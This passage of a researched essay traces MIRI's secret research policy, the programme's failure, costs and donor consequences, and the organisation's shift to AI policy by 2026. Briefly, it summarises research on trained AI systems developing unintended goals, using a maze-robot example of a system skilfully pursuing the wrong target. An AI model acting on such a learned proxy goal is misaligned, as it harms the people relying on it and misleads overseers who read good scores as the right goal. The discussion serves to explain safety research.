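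The second reader is right that a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person who knows it has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is about 18 percent with ten people and about 6 percent with three. But limiting the secret to three people means that seven colleagues who might have noticed a flaw in the idea never hear it. An army can often accept that because it knows what its secrets are for. MIRI needed those seven people more because it was still trying to find out whether its ideas were any good.

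One of the people interviewing Kwa had heard complaints from former staff whose work MIRI had divided up to contain dangerous information. He imagined it would be hard to build a component without knowing how it would be used or which design compromises would matter. Kwa had heard similar complaints. Another participant reported in the comments under *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* hearing that the confidentiality norms had been "fairly paralyzing" for some people. These complaints may well describe the years when the policy was in force, but they are all second-hand, with no names or dates.

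First-hand accounts are scarce because people who have promised not to discuss the research find it hard to explain publicly how secrecy affected it. A member of the LessWrong team, using MIRI as an example, warned a friend who was looking for alignment jobs not to accept secrets lightly. The team member worried that people who hold secrets can't give the true reasons for their beliefs, and eventually find it too much effort to talk to outsiders at all.

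MIRI let some staff work openly. Kmett, in a reply to Milchior, wrote that some of what he wanted to do "doesn't seem to work behind closed doors" because he needed much more outside feedback. He therefore worked mostly on related problems in the open, and helped with private projects when his experience was useful. He said he had greatly enjoyed his time at MIRI, about sixteen months, and that Soares had given him a lot of latitude. The researcher who came from an internship at OpenAI, whose work MIRI agreed to keep public, also expected to continue collaborating with other labs. Both arrived with a reputation or a research agenda of their own, and a junior engineer may have found it harder to ask for the same freedom.

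The evidence that privacy helped staff is still mainly Soares's reports from closed rooms and retreats. He expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly on balance, but he proposed no way to measure this.

### Not knowing what one may share

Kwa gives the most detailed account of how confidentiality affected daily research. He worked at MIRI on a small team that Soares advised, full time from September 2022 to March 2023 and then quarter time until September 2023. He started nearly two years after MIRI announced that its main private programme had failed, so his experience is only indirect evidence about the research donors funded in 2019 and 2020.

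According to Kwa, Soares kept most of his specific ideas from the team because they were too close to capabilities insights. He thought the team would probably fail with or without them, so the benefit of sharing them did not justify the risk. Members could share their own ideas as they saw fit but needed his approval to share his. The two were hard to separate because the project was meant to teach them Soares's way of thinking, so almost any idea might have come partly from him. Before telling an outsider anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which ideas it came from. Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all.

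Soares described the rule differently. He said he had made an agreement with one member, Vivek Hebbar, and that the others had promised privacy to Hebbar and were bound by Hebbar's judgement, not his. He said he had tried to explain this to the whole team but had perhaps not succeeded. If so, the researchers were more cautious than he required, which is plausible if they believed a mistake could be catastrophic.

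The caution delayed useful criticism. Shlegeris, who had left MIRI by then, eventually talked with the team and pointed out so many problems that Kwa said he would have left the project earlier had he heard them sooner. Shlegeris mainly argued that the team's ideas were not different enough from those of other computer scientists for them to expect easy discoveries. Soares had predicted this loss of outside feedback in 2018, although Kwa also blamed the disappointing results on the team's inexperience, Soares's research methods and difficulty communicating with him. A teammate who joined in May 2023 described a strongly positive experience and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life.

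Kwa later made a very rough estimate of the danger they had been guarding against. He gave a 15 percent chance that the team's way of thinking would be useful for building more capable AI. If it was, he thought it had a 15 percent chance of spreading to the wider field if the team was careful, and a 50 percent chance if its members talked to many people without publishing. These figures imply a risk of about 2 percent with care and 7.5 percent without it, a difference of roughly 5 percentage points. Earlier he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45 percent, which would raise the difference to about 16 points. He also explained that the team had worried because, if sharing carries the same risk whether or not the project succeeds, a team that will probably fail can easily do more harm than good by talking.

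Kwa now thinks the team should have shared more. He suggested that researchers work openly until they start producing impressive results and then go private, since a breakthrough is unlikely to arrive all at once. One reader objected that the earlier publications would already have given away the important information. Kwa replied that machine-learning researchers don't work out all the implications of what they read, so holding back the first impressive paper would probably be enough. A commenter on Taylor's post had argued the opposite, that by the time a group knows it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late to start keeping secrets. Kwa's team never reached that point, and after a year without impressive research, he was less concerned about sharing most of what they had done.

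## What became of the research

MIRI gave up on the main line of its private research in December 2020, less than four years after announcing it. Outsiders know what the researchers wanted to build and roughly when they lost hope, but very little about what they tried. Some of MIRI's public research from the same years was more successful. MIRI has since become mainly a policy and communications organisation.

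### High hopes in 2018

When Soares announced the nondisclosure policy, he wrote that none of the people behind the new directions expected the research "to die soon". Some of them hoped it might eventually lead to ways of tackling every basic alignment problem, by which he meant everything needed to make an AGI carry out limited tasks safely. He thought MIRI could very possibly clear up enough confusion in time to pass its understanding on to whoever built AGI.

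He based this on how the work was developing. It kept raising new questions that felt exciting, and ideas that had looked unrelated turned out to connect. The next steps also seemed to follow from the work itself more than they had in agent foundations. He knew there were many "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed" ways to attempt such a thing, but believed MIRI's approach had a chance.

These are signs that the subject is mathematically rich, but they are weaker evidence that it will produce something engineers can use before a deadline.

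### Steady progress without results

By December 2019 MIRI had added eight research staff in two years, and a ninth was due to join in February. MIRI (2019) said this would bring the research team to 20 and that it planned to hire around ten more by the end of 2021.

In the same post, Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected but felt steady, with each week leaving him less confused than the last. He and his colleagues would stare at a difficulty for hours and then realise they had been thinking about it wrongly. His one example was discovering that order theory was the right tool for three problems, which he didn't name, that had seemed quite different. Order theory is the mathematics of relations such as "comes before" or "contains", including cases where two things can't be ranked. For example, a toolbox with a hammer and a saw contains everything in a box with only a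 hammer, but a box with only a hammer and a box with only a saw can't be ranked this way.

He was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion, and had thought he would have more exciting results by then. He still expected such results on the main obstacles to alignment "reasonably soon". MIRI added that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, and that success over the next few years seemed likely but far from guaranteed.

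Feeling less confused each week turned out to be a poor guide to how close the researchers were to results, perhaps because they could feel this way without knowing how much confusion remained. Suppose a researcher clears up one confusion a week. The work takes about a year if there are 50 confusions and nearly twenty years if there are 1,000, but the first few months feel much the same either way. To his credit, Soares reported the lack of results as well as the feeling, so donors could decide which mattered more.

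### "Largely failed"

A year later, Soares told MIRI's supporters that the search for an alternative to gradient descent, the private research that had excited him most, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

This was a decision about where to spend their time. Soares hadn't shown that the idea was impossible, and he and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory behind it. He was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the domain was too hard, or the theory was flawed.

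Other researchers would want to know whether MIRI had executed a good idea badly, in which case a different team could try again, or whether the theory was wrong, in which case anyone drawn to the same approach should learn where it fails before spending years on it. But the announcement contained no technical account of the failure, so an outsider who wanted to replace gradient descent in 2021 learned only that some able people had tried for several years and become discouraged. Scientists often say nothing about projects that don't work, and MIRI was at least open about the outcome.

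MIRI stopped partly because the research was going slowly. Soares thought the field had a deadline, and that if progress was slow enough, it was better to switch to something with a real chance of affecting the first AGI systems. A project that needs twenty more years may be an excellent investment if AGI is forty years away and worthless if it is ten. MIRI could therefore have lost hope partly because it came to expect AGI sooner, even if the research was going no worse than before. Soares didn't estimate how long the project would have needed. In 2017, MIRI's senior staff thought there was a medium-to-high chance that nobody would build AGI by 2035. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

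The pandemic also contributed to MIRI's decision to stop the research. In March 2020 MIRI moved much of its work out of Berkeley, and many researchers spent the year living and working together in quieter, more rural places. They reported getting feedback sooner, running more decisive experiments and changing course more often. MIRI called the move away from the 2017 research the biggest of these changes. This fits Soares's earlier belief that researchers think better in seclusion, though here seclusion helped them decide to stop. They might have stopped sooner if they had received quicker feedback in 2018 or 2019.

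Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from work that particularly suited them. Others tried to rescue the 2017 research or turned to new experiments. MIRI didn't give numbers or names. It told supporters in a newsletter that it was "scaling back" the research and looking for approaches with better odds.

MIRI had not settled on a replacement for the research. It might support a wider range of projects, commit to one entirely new approach, or pursue some of the old ideas in a different form. Its leaders were no more hopeful than before about other groups' proposals, and didn't expect MIRI's next directions to resemble what was popular elsewhere.

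### What outsiders know about the private work

The public descriptions of the private research would fit on a page or two. They cover its aims, the use of Haskell and type theory, the remark about order theory, and the fact that researchers built software to test their intuitions. They don't include an algorithm, an experimental result, or an example of something that didn't work. MIRI didn't mention any plan to release the abandoned research in its December 2020 announcement.

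Edward Kmett wanted to create programming languages that are fast and also let people prove strong claims about what a program will do. Soares thought this very ambitious but worthwhile. After Kmett moved to Berkeley in 2019, MIRI said he contributed ideas and some practical grounding to its engineering projects. That suggests the private programme involved real software, but does not show what the software did.

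MIRI's own list of its publications gives a rough measure of how little it published in these years. The list has twelve entries for 2016 and eight for 2018 to 2021 combined. None of the eight is about new foundations for optimisation. There are no entries for 2022 or 2023, and all the later ones concern AI policy or evaluation. The list leaves out blog posts and code, where researchers sometimes release smaller results, so some work from the private programme could have come out in those forms.

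Failure might also have changed the case for secrecy. A theory that doesn't work is less likely to help anyone build AGI, so it is safer to publish, but a failed project can still contain a few clever and dangerous parts. Unlike its donors, MIRI knew which description better fit its research.

### The missing paper on tiling agents

Outsiders can follow one result for several years. In 2018, Soares said he had stumbled across a solution to the original tiling agents problem. In a footnote, he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", since he was no longer putting much time into writing papers.

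The problem concerns AI systems that can rewrite themselves or build successors. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of similar agents with similar goals. Those agents do the same, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. It is hard to explain how the original agent can be sure that the goals will survive.

If an agent acts only when it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe, then before building a successor it has to prove that everything the successor does will be safe too. It can't check each action in advance, because a successor worth building will think of things its builder did not. The agent therefore needs a general argument that the successor will act only on what it has proved, and that whatever the successor proves is true.

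A result in logic called Löb's theorem blocks the last step. If axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic prove "if P is provable, then P is true", they must also prove P. An agent that trusted every proof from its own axioms would accept "if 1=2 is provable, then 1=2", and by Löb's theorem its axioms would then prove that 1=2. So unless the axioms are contradictory, the agent can't establish that all proofs from them are reliable, and it can't fully trust a successor that reasons from the same axioms. It could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but each later successor would need weaker axioms still, and eventually no further successor would be possible. The Alignment Forum's glossary entry *Tiling Agents* gives this difficulty its usual name, the Löbian obstacle.

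Soares's paper does not seem to have appeared. MIRI's list has no paper on tiling from after 2015. In late 2024, Demski (2024) wrote in *Seeking Collaborators* that the subject had "many unpublished results and ideas", and that he knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing it. He had lost interest in the proof-based approach because he thought agents that reason with probabilities could avoid the obstacle in less suspicious ways.

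*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) still described Löb's theorem as a significant obstacle for agents that rely on proofs. Its introduction cites the 2013 paper and Stuart Armstrong's observation that the theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, but doesn't mention a solution by Soares.

They proved some basic results for agents that use probabilities. In the simplest, an agent chooses a complete plan in advance, covering everything it might observe. They assume that the world is "fair", meaning that the agent's rewards depend on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. Any plan that includes rewriting itself then leads to the same behaviour and reward as some plan that doesn't, so the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. They found this "not very satisfying", because the agent makes only one big decision and never has to trust a later version of itself.

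An agent that decides one step at a time is more realistic but can fall into a trap. In one example from Demski and colleagues, someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button, and erases its memory of the first choice before the second. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it is 80 percent sure that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green only $2, so it presses red both times and gets $5 instead of $10. Such an agent might want to rewrite itself, so the theorem for step-by-step agents has to assume that these traps don't arise. Demski and colleagues called their results mathematical sketches and said the subject was a long way from offering significant practical advice.

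If Soares's solution covered only agents that rely on proofs, the field may have lost little without it. Demski worked at MIRI until 2024 and could have seen it. A newcomer can't know whether Soares solved the problem, found a mistake later, or never got round to writing it up.

### What MIRI published meanwhile

MIRI did publish some research during the private programme, and other people found parts of it useful. One influential example is *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about trained systems that develop goals of their own. Larks had called it excellent.

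Suppose developers train a robot to find the exit of a maze, and every training maze has a green sign above the exit. A robot that learns to seek exits and one that learns to seek green signs will get identical scores, so the scores don't show which goal a robot has learned. If someone later hangs a green sign over a cupboard, the sign-seeking robot will search for the cupboard as skilfully as the other searches for the exit. The danger comes from this combination of skill and the wrong goal. Soares had made a similar point in 2018 with his example of evolution.

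MIRI said that working on the paper had significantly clarified its thinking, and that it was "extremely happy" with the conversations and research others produced in response. A year earlier, Soares had doubted that outsiders gained much from MIRI's papers. This paper shows that they sometimes did, perhaps because it explained a worry about ordinary machine learning that other researchers could recognise in their own systems.

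In 2020, MIRI considered Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism its two most interesting pieces of public work. Both are attempts to describe reasoning and choice with fewer unrealistic assumptions.

Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames. An AI system is part of the world it acts on, and people can draw the boundary between agent and environment in several places. The usual model of an agent assumes one clear boundary, with fixed channels that carry observations in and actions out. Garrabrant begins instead with a table. The rows are the choices open to whatever someone decides to call the agent, the columns are the ways everything else could be, and each cell is the resulting world.

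| The agent's choice | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Always take an umbrella | Umbrella in the rain | Umbrella on a dry day |
| Never take an umbrella | No umbrella in the rain | No umbrella on a dry day |
| Take one only if it rains | Umbrella in the rain | No umbrella on a dry day |
| Take one only if it stays dry | No umbrella in the rain | Umbrella on a dry day |

Someone with only the top two choices has to decide without knowing the weather, while someone with all four can respond to it. The table thus shows whether the agent can observe the rain without describing how it does so. Researchers can also redraw the boundary between agent and environment and make a new table. For instance, they can treat a whole football team as the agent, or treat one player as the agent and the rest of the team as part of the environment. MIRI hoped this would help with questions about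 agents inside other agents and about how an agent's decisions are ordered in time.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses about the world, gives each a probability, and adjusts the probabilities as evidence arrives. The best guarantees for this method assume that the truth is on the list. No machine can hold a complete description of a world that contains the machine, so the truth usually isn't on the list.

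Kosoy and Appel allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world and leave the rest open. The reasoner then has a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and it prepares for the worst case in that range. Suppose a bet pays $10 if a machine works, and the reasoner knows only that the chance is between 30 and 70 percent. The alternative is $4 for certain. An ordinary Bayesian might settle on 50 percent, value the bet at $5, and take it. An infra-Bayesian reasoner values it at $3, the average payout at the lowest probability, and takes the $4. This caution lets researchers prove guarantees about how well a reasoner will do even when it understands little of its surroundings. Kosoy thought the framework could extend the theory of machine learning to many problems that had seemed incompatible with it.

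Garrabrant and Ramana Kumar of DeepMind also argued publicly that researchers should prioritize alignment approaches that work well without the AI system having a model of people. Agent foundations research continued too, because the failure announced in December 2020 concerned only the 2017 directions. In 2021 Garrabrant published a method for inferring which events come before others from the statistical relations among them.

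Donors can't judge the quality of the private work from this public work. MIRI warned in 2020 that what it published was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". It also said it kept most of its other research programmes private by default, so as well as the failed project, donors were paying for other work they couldn't see.

### What it cost

MIRI's spending roughly doubled between 2018 and 2020 and exceeded its forecast each year. The table uses Larks's figure for 2018 spending and MIRI's figures for everything else.

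| Year | Forecast | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8M | about $3.75M |
| 2019 | $4.4M–$5.5M | about $6M |
| 2020 | $6.4M–$7.4M | just over $7.4M |

These amounts total just over $17 million. In a later appeal, MIRI gave a higher figure for 2020, $7.7 million, and said its team was then at its largest. It attributed most of that year's extra spending to moving staff and taking precautions during the pandemic.

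No public account shows how much of the money went to the private programme. MIRI said the 2017 research had been its "largest focus" for several years, but MIRI also paid for agent foundations, recruitment workshops and administration. The private programme cost more than $4 million if it received a quarter of the total, and more than $8 million if it received half. Donors don't know the programme's cost or its results, so they can't compare the two.

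### From alignment to policy

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans. For a time it had no overall plan for solving alignment, though it was willing to support ideas it thought had even a tiny chance of working. It continued some of the 2017 research and its agent foundations work on a smaller scale, and published long discussions in which its leaders explained why they thought most approaches to alignment would fail. It also helped set up office space for other AI safety groups. Its spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022, the lowest of any year from 2019 to 2024.

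MIRI found a new plan in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some MIRI staff more than they had expected, which made them more pessimistic about how much time remained. Politicians and the public also took the danger of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. In October 2023 MIRI announced that Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, would become chief executive. Soares became president. Bourgon was invited to a US Senate forum on AI that year, where majority leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking those present how likely they thought doomsday was.

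At the start of 2024, Bourgon announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI systems smarter than people until humanity understood them far better. In 2018 it had left outreach to others so that it could concentrate on the technical problem, but its leaders now thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve that problem in time.

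One MIRI staff member added a dissent to the announcement, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. The staff member wanted MIRI to do more technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and to aim its arguments at government scientists and decision-makers in AI companies.

Bourgon also said that MIRI would continue its alignment research and expand the research team. But MIRI closed the Agent Foundations team at the end of June 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that the change of strategy had "eliminated" the team, and that he had spent much of the first half of the year taking part in the decision and then looking for work. MIRI put it more gently in its newsletter, saying that Garrabrant and his colleagues would continue as independent researchers. That autumn, Demski offered to teach volunteers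 about tiling agents, though he had no funding for the project, and invited small monthly donations to support himself.

The older, mostly public research outlasted the secret programme by about three and a half years before it also ended at MIRI. By then, MIRI had become a different kind of organisation from the one a donor might have supported for its mathematics in 2016 and kept supporting through the years of secrecy.

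In December 2024 a member of MIRI's communications staff said that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". MIRI (2024) said it had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019 because it had received major donations in 2020 and 2021, and had then reduced its ambitions for alignment research while it rethought its strategy. The cryptocurrency gifts of 2021 therefore partly funded the search for a new strategy.

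### MIRI in 2025 and 2026

MIRI built up two new teams for its new strategy, one for communications and one for technical governance. Howe reports in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that the communications team had two staff at the start of 2024. By December 2025 it had about seven, counting Soares and Yudkowsky. The technical governance team studies how countries could stop the development of superintelligence, for example by monitoring the computer chips needed to train large AI systems.

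In September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. The governance team helped draft a treaty to accompany it, then expanded the draft into a proposal for an international agreement. Soares had hoped in 2018 to find an alternative to gradient descent, but he was now trying to persuade governments to stop companies from using it to build superintelligence.

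That December, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and end the year with $10 million in reserve. It wanted another $6 million so that it could cover two years of spending. MIRI didn't know how many of its old supporters would pay for its new work. It didn't mention the nondisclosure policy in the appeal.

The fundraiser raised about $3.4 million, including matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI estimated that about 350 people gave, close to the numbers in 2017 and 2018. Of these, 195 were new donors, but the 155 returning donors supplied 62 percent of the individual donations. MIRI had evidently kept the support of some earlier donors, though their donations don't show what they thought of the failed research, because they were funding something else.

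Two much larger gifts followed in early 2026. In January, an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to bring the fundraiser to its goal, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million soon after. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded Good Ventures, which had funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI during the years of undisclosed research. MIRI said that its reserves had roughly tripled and that it was in a very strong position for the next few years.

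MIRI's central forecast for 2026 was $8 million of spending, about what it spent in 2020. It planned to put $3.2 million into outreach, $2.6 million into operations and $2.3 million into research, most of it on governance. It still did a small amount of technical alignment research in-house.

In 2026, MIRI started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI, and published policy memos. In one memo, it collected statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures as evidence that China wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI. In another, it explained that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in geometry. In October, Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares saw a better than even chance that humanity had less than ten years left, and that he had stopped saving for retirement.

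MIRI's staff have said a little about secrecy since the change of strategy. For example, an employee said in a discussion of the 2025 fundraiser that the old policy came from fear of speeding up AI progress. In the same discussion, staff said that MIRI wanted the freedom to try a number of "weird things", each with a small chance of working, "without exhaustive justification of each one", and was looking for donors who would accept that.

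Donors still have to trust MIRI. Howe wrote that the communications team was holding back news of at least one large project until the time was right, which is ordinary practice for a team planning a launch. But donors can now read the book, the governance papers and the draft agreement, and ask people in government whether these were useful. They may still find it very hard to tell whether any of this makes an international agreement more likely.
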